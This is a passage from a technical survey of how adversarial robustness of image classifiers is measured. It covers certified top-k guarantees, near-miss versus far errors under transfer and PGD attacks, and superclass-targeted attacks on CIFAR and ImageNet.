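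With σ = 0.5 and the vote from the earlier example (husky 70%, malamute 25%, cat 4%, truck 1%), the radius is 0.30 for k = 1, 0.57 for k = 2 and 0.71 for k = 3. The attacker's main difficulty here is raising the weakest rival above "husky". If "husky" instead had 40% and three rivals had 20% each, the radius would rise only from 0.15 for k = 1 to 0.21 for k = 3. The three rivals are equally close to "husky", so the radius rises only because the votes that the attacker can move have to be split among them.

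Jia and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can hold for every network with the same vote shares. They use 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence. Their default method divides the remaining 0.1% among all the classes, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of error per class on ImageNet. The confidence level had little effect on their results, which suggests that dividing the 0.1% among many classes does not weaken the certificates much.

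The table gives certified top-k accuracy at σ = 0.5, which is the share of test images whose true class has a certified radius of at least 0.5.

| k | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 58.8% | not reported |
| 3 | 67.2% | 57.8% |
| 5 | not reported | 62.8% |

Increasing k from 1 to 3 adds 22.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 on ImageNet. The networks and images differ, and so does the share of classes that k = 3 covers, which is 30% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on ImageNet. An L2 distance of 0.5 is also a small perturbation. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

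These certificates are weak against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely, because changing just five pixels can produce an L2 distance of 3.9. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps a random selection of pixels, blanks out the rest and takes the vote over many such selections. For five arbitrarily changed pixels on ImageNet, this method certifies a top-3 accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 9.0% from converting the L2 guarantee.

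### Guarantees against patches

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces everything inside one small region of the image, as a sticker on an object would. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CostCert, a deterministic method for certifying top-k predictions against such attacks. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with a different part hidden, and each label counts as one vote. A patch can affect only the votes from copies in which some of it is visible.

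In one example, 17 copies of a panda photograph give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "cat" and 4 to "dog". A patch controls three of the panda votes, which leaves "panda" with 6 safe votes. Earlier methods compared "panda" with each rival separately. Either "cat" or "dog" could reach 7 votes with the patch's three votes, so those methods could not guarantee "panda" a place in the top two. But the attacker has only three votes in total, and lifting both rivals to 6 takes four, so "panda" must stay in the top two. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, separate comparisons in effect count the attacker's same votes toward each of the 999 rivals.

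The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard, an earlier defence, also compares rival classes separately but discards some suspicious votes, which slightly lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

| k | Separate comparisons | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
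| 5 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

The columns for separate comparisons and CostCert are for the same classifier with the same votes. Raising k from 1 to 5 adds 11 points with one proof and 25 with the other, so a certified top-k score depends on the quality of the proof as well as the robustness of the network.

### Images with more than one right answer

Some errors under attack barely count as errors, because the image shows two things and its label names only one. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset in which an image labelled "highway" may show a road through farmland. An attack that changes the prediction for such an image from "highway" to "annual crop" does little harm.

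Leino and Fredrikson object that Jia and colleagues' method of certifying test images requires knowing the true class, which a classifier in use doesn't. An alternative is to require the set of top k classes to stay the same, but this can be stricter than ordinary robustness. Suppose the logits are 5.0 for "husky", 2.1 for "malamute" and 2.0 for "wolf", and an attacker can move each by up to 0.5. "Husky" stays first, but "wolf" can replace "malamute" in the top two.

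A relaxed form of top-k robustness requires only that the set of top k predictions stays the same for *some* k up to a limit K. The classifier can then return a single label when it is safe, a larger set when it is not, and no answer if even the largest permitted set could change. A stricter version, *affinity robustness*, also requires the set to fit inside a permitted group of classes, such as a superclass.

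An ordinary certified network rejected 39% of EuroSAT's highway test images. A network trained to certify sets of up to three labels certified 72% of those images, often with sensible pairs such as "highway" and "residential buildings". On CIFAR-100, with an L2 budget of 0.141, certified accuracy was 28.1% for single labels, 36.0% for sets of up to five labels and 32.3% for sets within one superclass.

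When a benchmark's images have several official labels, the measure also needs a rule for how many of them must stay in the top k. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring all of them to stay. Reza and colleagues count an attack as successful once any true label drops out, but the difference that guides their attack becomes positive only when all the true labels have dropped out.

### Top k as a substitute for semantic grading

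Measures based on the top k predictions need no class hierarchy, and the top k classes are often related. When Leino and Fredrikson trained a CIFAR-100 network to certify sets of up to five labels, without using the superclasses, 78% of its certified sets fell within one superclass. A set with a single label always falls within one superclass, so the share among larger sets is probably lower.

No value of k suits every benchmark. With k = 5, a random ranking would keep the true class in the top k half the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of the time on ImageNet. A CIFAR-100 superclass contains five classes, but ImageNet has 117 other breeds for each dog breed. An attack that ranks any five of them above the true breed defeats top-5 robustness even if it only confuses dogs with other dogs, while the model still counts as robust to attack B, which puts "toaster" first.

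Top-k robust accuracy makes more sense for systems that show people a list of predictions. Zhou and colleagues mention shopping apps that match a photograph to products and apps that identify medicinal herbs. A top-5 guarantee keeps the right product on the screen, where a shopper can still pick it. The same guarantee is much less reassuring for the herb app, since a toxic plant could be listed first.

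The runner-up share has the same weakness as distances between a network's internal features, since the classes it treats as similar vary from network to network. Labelling a komondor "mop" counts as a mild error for a network that ranked "mop" second on the unaltered photograph, but as a severe one for a network that ranked it fiftieth.

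## How many successful attacks land on a similar class

The more often attacks produce near misses, the more the choice of score matters. Ozbulak and colleagues counted near misses on ImageNet using transfer attacks, and Ma and colleagues counted them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using attacks that use the network's weights. Both found far more than chance would produce, but how many more depends on how the classes are grouped, how the attack works and which images it starts from.

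### Transfer attacks on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all labelled correctly, about 38% of the validation set. The networks ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to two then-new vision transformers. They used one network to alter the images and tested the results on the other six. The attacks were PGD, with 50 rounds and a budget of 38/255, and Carlini–Wagner, which has no fixed budget.

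This gave 289,244 successful transfers, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini–Wagner. Each attack and each pair of networks counts separately, so the average source image appears about 15 times.

71.1% of these transfers ended in one of the unaltered image's top five classes. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6%, but its tables give 71.1%.) One of those five classes is correct, so these errors all fell on the other four. A wrong class picked at random would be one of those four only 0.4% of the time. The classes ranked second and third, both wrong, account for 59.6% of the transfers.

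With WordNet groups as superclasses, 84.6% of the transfers that started from a photograph of a canine ended on another canine class. The figure was 71.4% for birds and 46.9% for crustaceans.

### Correcting for chance

Wrong answers are more likely to fall within the correct class's group when that group is large, even if they are unrelated to similarity. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong class picked uniformly at random for a canine photograph would be another canine 12.9% of the time (129/999). For a group of n classes, this chance level is (n − 1)/999. The table compares some of the groups with their chance levels.

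| Group | Classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Chance level | Multiple of chance | Errors in the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 | 80.0% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% | 33 | 77.1% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 59 | 80.1% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 | 68.7% |
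| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 63.8% |

There are almost as many device classes as canine classes, but only 33.7% of device errors stayed in the group, so group size alone does not explain the canine figure. Canines have similar bodies, while "device" is a loose category of things that need not look alike.

The correction also changes the order of the groups. Canines have the highest raw share in the table and the largest excess in percentage points (72), but crustaceans have by far the highest multiple of chance. The highest possible multiple depends on group size. If every error had stayed within its group, the multiple would have been 7.7 for canines and 125 for crustaceans. Reporting the raw share beside its chance level is therefore more informative than reporting either correction alone.

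A uniform chance level could also mislead if networks tend to classify damaged images as dogs. The results for artifacts, ImageNet's human-made objects, count against such a tendency. Of the transfers that started from an artifact, 89.3% ended on another artifact, so at most 10.7% can have ended on a canine, which is less than the 12.9% expected by chance.

Canines make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successful transfers, because their predicted labels are easier to flip.

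### How the attack and the images affect the share

The altered images came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). For each image, they targeted a random wrong class, and if the attack failed they tried another, up to five times. After every round, they checked whether the other six networks had changed their labels, and they kept the smallest change to the image that worked.

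Aiming at similar classes therefore does not explain the near misses. The random target for a canine photograph is another canine only 12.9% of the time, yet 84.6% of the errors were canine. The attack typically targeted a class like "toaster", and the victim network predicted one like "malamute", much as in the earlier example of a targeted attack that misses.

Keeping only the smallest successful change to each image makes the attack more likely to land on a similar class. At that size, the first wrong class has just overtaken the true one, and it is likely to be a class the network already ranked highly. A larger change might have moved the same image to a less similar one.

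Ozbulak and colleagues chose a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, to get a large number of transfers. Within that limit, random noise or a uniform shift in brightness changed the label of 9,615 of the 19,025 images on at least one network, so an attack is often unnecessary. Many successful changes were smaller than the limit. When the larger vision transformer was the surrogate and AlexNet the victim, successful PGD changes averaged about 20/255, still well above the usual budget.

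Attacks also changed the predicted class much more easily for some images than for others. The source-image study ranked images by the runner-up class's probability divided by the top class's. The table shows how often attacks transferred from the larger vision transformer to AlexNet.

| Source images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.2% | 12.5% |
| Tenth with the most distant runner-up | 1.7% | 0.0% |
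| Quarter with the most distant runner-up | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Quarter with the closest runner-up | 75.1% | 41.5% |
| Tenth with the closest runner-up | 88.2% | 62.4% |

These rates imply that the quarter of images with the closest runner-up supplied about 55% of the successful PGD transfers for this pair of networks and about 83% of the Carlini–Wagner transfers. In many of these transfers, a wrong class was already close to being the top prediction before the attack, which helps explain why so many errors fell in the original top five.

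For these reasons, the shares apply to attackers who have no access to the victim network and alter an image just enough to change its label. An attacker with the victim's weights may be able to reach classes that the shares don't reflect. In tests by Filus and Cruz-Duarte, PGD reached 99% of even the least similar targets on an undefended ImageNet network.

Within these limits, the canine result is stable across attacks and models. The share of successful attacks that landed on a similar class was 85.7% for PGD and 83.2% for Carlini–Wagner, and it ranged from 80.2% for SqueezeNet to 91.0% for DenseNet-121. The share for birds varied more across models, from 60.0% for the smaller vision transformer to 83.3% for ResNet-50.

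### Direct attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ma and colleagues ran twenty iterations of untargeted PGD with full access to the network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then measured what share of the wrong predictions were still in the true superclass. For a network trained with TRADES, the share was 77.14% on CIFAR-10 and 38.22% on CIFAR-100.

They compare these shares with the probability that a random superclass is the right one, which is 50% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. The exact chance levels are slightly lower, because a wrong answer cannot be the true class. On CIFAR-100, 4 of the 99 wrong classes are near misses, or 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, 5 of the 9 wrong classes are near misses for an animal and 3 of 9 for a vehicle, which averages 46.7% over the test set.

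The CIFAR-10 average doesn't account for animals being easier to attack than vehicles. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* gives the robust accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class for an adversarially trained network under PGD. Based on those figures, animals account for 72% of the errors. This would raise the chance level slightly, to 49.3%, which is still well below 77%.

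The CIFAR-100 figure of 38.22% is less certain, because the accuracies in the same paper imply a much lower share. Under the attack, the TRADES network gave the right class for 26.69% of images and the right superclass for 41.47%. This means 14.78% of all images were near misses and 73.31% were errors, so near misses made up 20.2% of errors. Ma and colleagues do not explain the gap. For CIFAR-10, the share implied by the accuracies is within half a percentage point of the reported share.

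They also tested a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100 with five superclasses of five classes each. The table includes the share of successful attacks that land on a similar class, as implied by the subset's accuracies, and both versions of the CIFAR-100 result. All of these results are for TRADES training.

| Benchmark | Near-miss share under PGD | Near-miss share on unaltered images | Chance level | Points above chance (PGD) | Multiple of chance (PGD) |
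|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 77.4% | 46.7% | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| 25-class subset | 57.6% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 40.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, as reported | 38.2% | 34.8% | 4.0% | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, from accuracies | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.0% | 16.1 | 5.0 |

In the reported figures, CIFAR-100 has the lower raw share but exceeds chance by more, both in percentage points and as a multiple. With the share implied by the accuracies, it exceeds chance by more only as a multiple. Either way, comparing 77% with 38% doesn't show that errors on CIFAR-100 are less related to similarity, because the raw shares don't account for how few near-miss classes each image has.

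#### Similar shares, more far errors

For the TRADES network, the near-miss share was almost the same for unaltered and attacked images. Ma and colleagues concluded that an image altered by untargeted PGD is "just as ineffective as an unperturbed one" at reducing superclass accuracy.

An untargeted attack on two adversarially trained networks caused about three to five times as many far errors, meaning predictions of a dissimilar class, as no attack, even though it does not aim at them. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the TRADES network's total error rate from 20.3% to 51.1% and its far errors from 4.3% to 11.9% of all images. On a network trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training, far errors rose from 2.5% to 12.6%.

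The TRADES network confused much the same kinds of classes with and without an attack, which suggests that the attacks exploited weaknesses related to what the images show. Attacks that exploited unrelated weaknesses should produce errors that are spread differently from the network's ordinary mistakes. The match was looser for the network with ordinary adversarial training, whose near-miss share on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.75% on unaltered images to 75.56% under attack.

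Both sets of shares date from 2021, and robust networks have improved since. The TRADES network classified 48.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD, while the best network in the RobustBench tables classifies 73.71% correctly under AutoAttack, a harder test. The newer network makes about half as many errors, and the share of them that land on a similar class may differ.

### Why untargeted attacks drift towards similar classes

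An untargeted attack may end in any wrong class, but its gradient favours some of them from the start. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, work out which. In the last layer of a network, each class j has a weight vector wⱼ, and its logit is the product of wⱼ with the image's internal features h. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is pⱼ − yⱼ, as before, where yⱼ is now 1 for the true class y and 0 for all others. Its slope with respect to the features is then

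∇ₕL = Σⱼ≠ᵧ pⱼ (wⱼ − wᵧ).

Each wrong class pulls the features towards its own weight vector and away from the true class's, with a strength equal to its probability pⱼ. For the husky photograph, "malamute" has a probability of 38% and "toaster" 0.06%, so the first step pulls over 600 times as hard towards "malamute". This raises the probability of "malamute", which strengthens the pull in the next step.

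Hou and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at similar classes, which they call *hard-class pairs*. They use a simpler version of the formula that omits the term for the true class, on the assumption that the network classifies unaltered images perfectly. That step is questionable, since the weight on the true class always equals the combined weight on the wrong ones. Their conclusion still holds, because the probabilities also determine the weight on each wrong class in the full formula.

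Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Under twenty rounds of PGD, their baseline network labelled almost half of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. If errors were spread evenly, each wrong class would get at most 11% of the images. They then trained a network with extra weight on hard-class pairs, and the share of dogs labelled as cats fell to 30.6%. Near-miss rates therefore depend on training as well as on the classes in a benchmark.

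#### Which classes turn into which

A near-miss share combines all the classes into one number. An *attack confusion matrix* gives the rate for each pair of classes at which an attack makes a network classify images of class i as class j. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, computed such matrices for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. They used twenty steps of PGD at 8/255, once without a target and once with each of the nine wrong classes as the target.

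On the adversarially trained network, the untargeted attack's success depended clearly on superclass. The attack could fairly easily make the network mistake one animal for another, but its success rate from vehicles to animals was close to zero. Bai and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network better at telling superclasses apart.

This is compatible with the far errors that Ma and colleagues found on 12.6% of images with a similar network, because their figure combines many pairs of classes. CIFAR-10 has 48 pairs of classes from different superclasses, counting each direction separately, and 42 pairs from the same one. Spread over these pairs, the errors from Ma and colleagues average about 2.6% for a pair from different superclasses and 9.5% for a pair from the same one. Each particular far error can therefore be rare even though far errors together affect one image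 in eight. An attack aimed at far errors may also reach classes that an untargeted attack rarely reaches.

Bai and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' weights. They removed the non-linear parts of each network, such as the activation functions, which left one weight vector over the input pixels for each class. They then measured the cosine between each pair of vectors. In the robust network, it was close to +1 for classes in the same superclass and close to −1 for classes in different superclasses. The ordinary network's cosines did not separate so clearly by superclass. They found the same pattern on several other datasets and in the distances between the classes' average features.

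By the linear-model formula given earlier, an attacker can do little to raise a wrong class's score relative to the true class's when their weight vectors are close. This similarity alone would make similar classes harder to reach, so it does not explain near misses. Similar classes are easier to reach only if their scores also start close enough behind the true class's score, as "malamute" does behind "husky".

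The class-wise study provides matrices for six benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The matrices are roughly symmetrical, so if the attack often turns class A into class B, it usually turns B into A as well. On STL-10, whose ten classes are also animals and vehicles, the attack turned almost no dogs into trucks. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it often turned 6 into 8 and 8 into 6. Digits have no superclasses, and 6 is no closer in meaning to 8 than to 7, so the similarity that matters there is shape.

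Near misses are also concentrated in a few classes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 71.6% of automobiles under PGD but only 25.3% of cats. Cats had the lowest accuracy in all 20 combinations of four defences and five attacks, which suggests that the images are partly responsible. On ImageNet, the gap between the most and least robust of 12 randomly chosen classes reached about 80 points. The average near-miss share for a whole benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to a particular class.

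### How many near misses are defensible labels

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of the transferred errors "plausible misclassifications". They infer this from the class tree and the original top five predictions, without checking whether each new label fits the photograph. A plausible label can still be false, as when a husky is labelled a malamute. The new label is defensible only if the benchmark's own label was wrong or the photograph also shows something from the other class.

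Wrong benchmark labels probably explain few of the canine near misses. A mislabelled photograph could enter the study only if all seven networks predicted its wrong label. That can happen when the training images contain the same mistake, for instance if annotators regularly confused two breeds, but this requirement should exclude many isolated errors. It also excludes many difficult photographs, so the 19,025 images are probably less ambiguous than ImageNet as a whole.

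Photographs with several objects are more likely to affect the count of far errors. Suppose a picture labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard, and an attack changes the answer to "computer keyboard". The new label is correct, but a score based on superclasses may count it as a far error because furniture and electronic equipment are in different groups. Excluding near misses would not remove such cases.

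The results for artifacts are consistent with this. Only 1.6% of the errors on mechanisms stayed in their group, but 63.8% were in the network's top five for the unaltered image. For electronic equipment, the figures were 12.6% and 64.9%. These distant classes could have ranked highly because the picture contained a second object, or because objects from different groups can look alike, as the komondor and the mop do. The background may also contribute, since the class-wise study made its most vulnerable class more robust by changing only the background of the images.

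The class tree and the network's ranking are not enough to separate these causes. People would have to look at each photograph and judge whether the new label is correct. Without that check, we know that 84.6% of canine errors landed on similar classes, but we don't know what share landed on correct labels.

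## Whether the attack must aim at the error being counted

An untargeted attack ends on one wrong class per image. Sorting its results into near misses and far errors therefore counts the errors it happened to cause, but does not show which other errors were possible.

Suppose a classifier gives a husky photograph logits of 5.0 for "Siberian husky", 4.5 for "malamute" and 1.0 for "truck", and the budget is large enough to produce either wrong label. In its first round, an untargeted attack pushes about 33 times as hard towards "malamute" as towards "truck", because the push towards each wrong class is proportional to that class's probability. The label changes to "malamute", and the image counts as correct under superclass robust accuracy, even though a targeted attack could have changed the label to "truck".

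Running an untargeted attack for more rounds does not necessarily cause more superclass errors. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted PGD at 8/255 on a CIFAR-100 network trained without defence. After 20 rounds, the network gave the right class for 0.01% of images but the right superclass for 24.89%. After 200 rounds, it gave the right superclass for 24.94%.

### An attack aimed at far errors

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to try the far classes one at a time:

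1. List every class outside the true superclass.
2. Choose one of them as the target, and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Run a fixed number of rounds of targeted PGD, with steps of ε/4.
4. If the classifier now gives the target class, stop. The attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise, cross the target off the list and return to step 2. If the list is empty, the attack has failed.

They call this the "worst-case" attack, although it only has to reach the easiest far target. The share of images on which it fails is a measure of superclass robust accuracy.

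They also designed a *hierarchical network* to resist far errors. One small network predicts the superclass, and a separate small network for each superclass predicts the class within it. The final probability is a product, for example

P(husky) = P(dog) · P(husky | dog).

Each small network is adversarially trained separately. The table compares the superclass robust accuracy of this design with that of a single network at 8/255, first under untargeted PGD and then under the far-targeted attack.

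| Network and training | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, far-targeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-100, far-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ordinary | 79.73% | 0.00% | 24.89% | 0.0% |
| Single, PGD adversarial training | 87.40% | 72.00% | 37.80% | 24.6% |
| Single, TRADES | 88.15% | 79.76% | 41.47% | 30.0% |
| Hierarchical, ordinary | 65.46% | 0.00% | 29.25% | 4.0% |
| Hierarchical, PGD adversarial training | 86.38% | 79.52% | 30.53% | 25.8% |
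| Hierarchical, TRADES | 86.07% | 81.23% | 32.86% | 29.2% |

Under the untargeted attack, the undefended CIFAR-10 network looks almost as good as the adversarially trained ones, but the far-targeted attack makes it put every image in the wrong superclass. The far-targeted attack also raises the far errors of the single network with PGD adversarial training from 12.6% of images to 28.0%.

The hierarchical design clearly helps on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, where it gains 7.5 points with fewer parameters than the single network. The evidence on CIFAR-100 is much weaker. Ma and colleagues ran the far-targeted attack on only 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, so the gain of 1.2 points equals 12 images. With 200 rounds, the gain shrinks to four images. The hierarchical network for CIFAR-100 also has 21 parts and about four times as many total parameters as the single network.

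Even the far-targeted attack can miss errors. Ma and colleagues also attacked the hierarchical CIFAR-100 networks through the superclass network alone, trying each wrong superclass in turn. On the version with ordinary training, this left 0.00% of images classified in the right superclass, while 200 rounds against the whole network left 3.30%. On the two adversarially trained versions, the attack on the whole network was stronger. An evaluator could run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail.

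### The cost of trying every far class

An image survives the far-targeted attack only after the attack has tried every far class. On CIFAR-100 that means 95 targets, or 1,900 gradient computations at 20 rounds each, compared with 20 for one untargeted run. An ImageNet dog has 870 far classes if 130 classes count as dogs, which means 17,400 gradient computations. The more robust the network, the more images need the full number of computations.

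Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, looked for cheaper methods. One is to start with the far class that has the highest logit on the unaltered image and to give up after a few targets, much as AutoAttack limits itself to nine. Another is to run a single attack with a loss that covers the whole superclass. With S for the set of classes in the true superclass, one such loss is

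L = maxᵢ∉S zᵢ − maxᵢ∈S zᵢ,

the highest far logit minus the highest logit inside the superclass. It is positive exactly when the classifier makes a far error. Another is

L = −ln Σᵢ∈S pᵢ,

which rises as the superclass loses probability. All probabilities add up to 1, so this also raises the combined probability of the far classes.

Summing the cross-entropies of the classes in S works badly. If S has n classes, the slope of that sum with respect to the logit of class j in S is n·pⱼ − 1. In the earlier example with "toaster", where "husky" has a probability of 62% and "malamute" 38%, the slope is +0.24 for "husky" and −0.24 for "malamute". The attack would therefore begin by raising the logit of "husky", the correct label. Kumano and colleagues attribute the poor results of this loss to the same kind of conflict, in which each term pushes one class down and all the others up, including those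 in the same superclass.

The table gives their results for adversarially trained networks attacked with 100 rounds of PGD at 8/255. They stopped each attack only when the predicted label fell outside the image's superclass, so the untargeted attack could continue after reaching a wrong class within the same superclass. The first two rows show results for the best of several loss functions, and the other rows use cross-entropy.

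| Attack | CIFAR-100 superclass accuracy | Time | ImageNet superclass accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 43.1% | 2 min | 26.1% | 2 min |
| One loss for the whole superclass | 26.3% | 1 min | 21.7% | 2 min |
| Far class with the highest logit | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| Five far classes with the highest logits | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| All far classes, highest logit first | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
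| All far classes, in numerical order | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |

An attack using one well-chosen loss finds nearly all the far errors that the full search finds, in at most about 1% of the time. The gap between untargeted and far-targeted attacks is smaller on ImageNet, but its superclasses contain only 1.79 classes on average, and a near miss is impossible for a class that is alone in its superclass. Putting all the dog classes in one superclass would probably widen the gap.

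Kumano and colleagues advise against making a search over many targets the standard test, because few researchers have the computing resources to run it. Attacks that need less computation, though, risk overstating robustness when a defence has trained against the same loss. Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an extra loss term for the superclass, the same −ln Σ pᵢ as above, and also used this combined loss to create the training images. An untargeted attack with the combined loss left 81.12% of test images in the right superclass, but the far-targeted attack left only 22.34%. On a network trained without the extra term, the two attacks gave similar results, 77.97% and 77.44%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. The training may have made the untargeted attack miss the far errors without removing them.

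### Random targets and feature denoising

The opposite mismatch arises when researchers use targeted attacks to support a claim about errors in general. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) followed the targeted protocol of the logit pairing paper. They noticed that small changes to an image's pixels produce large, noisy changes in a network's internal features. They added blocks that smooth these features, mostly by averaging each position with others that have similar features, and trained the network on images altered towards random targets.

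At a budget of 16/255, Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 with denoising blocks labelled 55.7% of the ImageNet validation images correctly after 10 rounds of PGD with random targets, and 42.6% after 2,000 rounds. The same network without the blocks scored 52.5% and 39.2% under the same attacks. They saw diminishing returns between 1,000 and 2,000 rounds. The 2,000-round search was far more thorough than the ten-round test of logit pairing, but each image still had only one target.

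Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retested the published networks on 1,000 images, adding an untargeted attack. They compared these networks with one trained by their own method, LLR, which makes a network's loss nearly linear around each image. For the 4/255 tests, they trained all three networks themselves.

| Budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random-target success |
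|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Adversarial training (Xie and colleagues) | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With denoising blocks (Xie and colleagues) | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The denoising network's accuracy falls from 42.6% under random targets to 7.5% under an untargeted attack, which can cause any error. The random-target attack removed about 35% of the correct answers the network gave on unaltered images, and the untargeted attack removed 89%. Qin and colleagues also used a different loss, a different optimiser and 20 random starts per image, which may have made their untargeted attack stronger. But their random-target attack used the same methods and reached its target on only 38% of images,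 so the change of goal probably explains most of the gap.

The random-target success rates also roughly indicate how many wrong classes the attack can reach. A rate of 38% corresponds to about 380 of the 999 wrong classes for an average image, and 0.4% to about four. At 4/255, random targets are nearly useless for comparing the networks, because the attack succeeded on only four images in 1,000 against both LLR and the denoising network, even though LLR is 8.1 points better under the untargeted attack.

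Qin and colleagues doubt that 16/255 is a fair budget. In their example photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. They suspect that changes this large violate the requirement that a person should not notice them. If so, the 7.5% accuracy partly reflects changes to what the picture shows, and the same objection would apply to the 42.6%.

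A network based on the denoising design also won a 2018 competition, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers at a budget of 32/255. Those attackers had no access to the network's weights, so the result does not conflict with the low accuracy that Qin and colleagues found.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

A defence can score much lower on one measure than on the others and still rank first on all of them. At 16/255, the three networks tested by Qin and colleagues rank in the same order under untargeted and random-target attacks. But the denoising blocks' advantage shrinks from 3.4 points under random targets on the full validation set to 1.2 points under the untargeted attack on 1,000 images. Gowal and colleagues found no clear advantage for the blocks under the MultiTargeted attack.

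The comparison between single and hierarchical networks gives clearer evidence that rankings can change. The table shows the hierarchical network's accuracy minus the single network's, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Ma and colleagues report. A negative number means the single network was more accurate.

| Benchmark and training | Exact class, untargeted attack | Superclass, untargeted attack | Superclass, far-targeted attack |
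|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | −3.8 | −1.0 | +7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | −2.1 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| 25-class subset, PGD | +1.7 | −7.4 | +10.1 |
| 25-class subset, TRADES | +4.4 | −3.2 | +10.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | unclear | −7.3 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | −4.7 | −8.6 | −0.8 |

(The unclear entry is due to a discrepancy in the paper, which gives the hierarchical network's accuracy as both 20.28% and 22.28%. The single network's 21.36% lies between them.)

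The single network has higher superclass accuracy in all six comparisons under the untargeted attack, but the hierarchical network has higher accuracy in five of them under the far-targeted attack. Both columns are meant to measure the same property, so the reversals occur because the untargeted attack misses many far errors. The far-targeted results are more reliable because they give a lower upper bound on robust superclass accuracy for every network in the table.

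On CIFAR-10, the rankings also differ between the first and last columns, where each attack aims at the errors being counted. The single network is better at keeping the exact class and the hierarchical one is better at keeping the superclass, so the choice of score itself appears to change which network ranks higher. This evidence comes from only two pairs of networks and fairly short PGD attacks, and a stronger untargeted attack could change the first column.

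Ma and colleagues found another reversal on CIFAR-100 when they compared a network trained on untargeted adversarial examples with one trained on images altered towards random far classes. The second network had higher superclass accuracy under untargeted PGD (41.30% compared with 37.80%) but lower accuracy under 200 rounds of the far-targeted attack (21.0% compared with 24.0%). Training against one random far class at a time evidently gave less protection than untargeted training did against an attacker who can try all the far classes.

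The choice of attack can change how networks rank, even when the same errors are counted. Qin and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same size, one trained with adversarial training and the other with LLR. Under untargeted PGD, the adversarially trained network had slightly higher accuracy, at 55.26% to 54.95%. Under an attack that targeted every wrong class in turn, the LLR network had higher accuracy, at 52.81% to 49.79%. Both tests count every misclassification, so only the strength of the search can explain the reversal.

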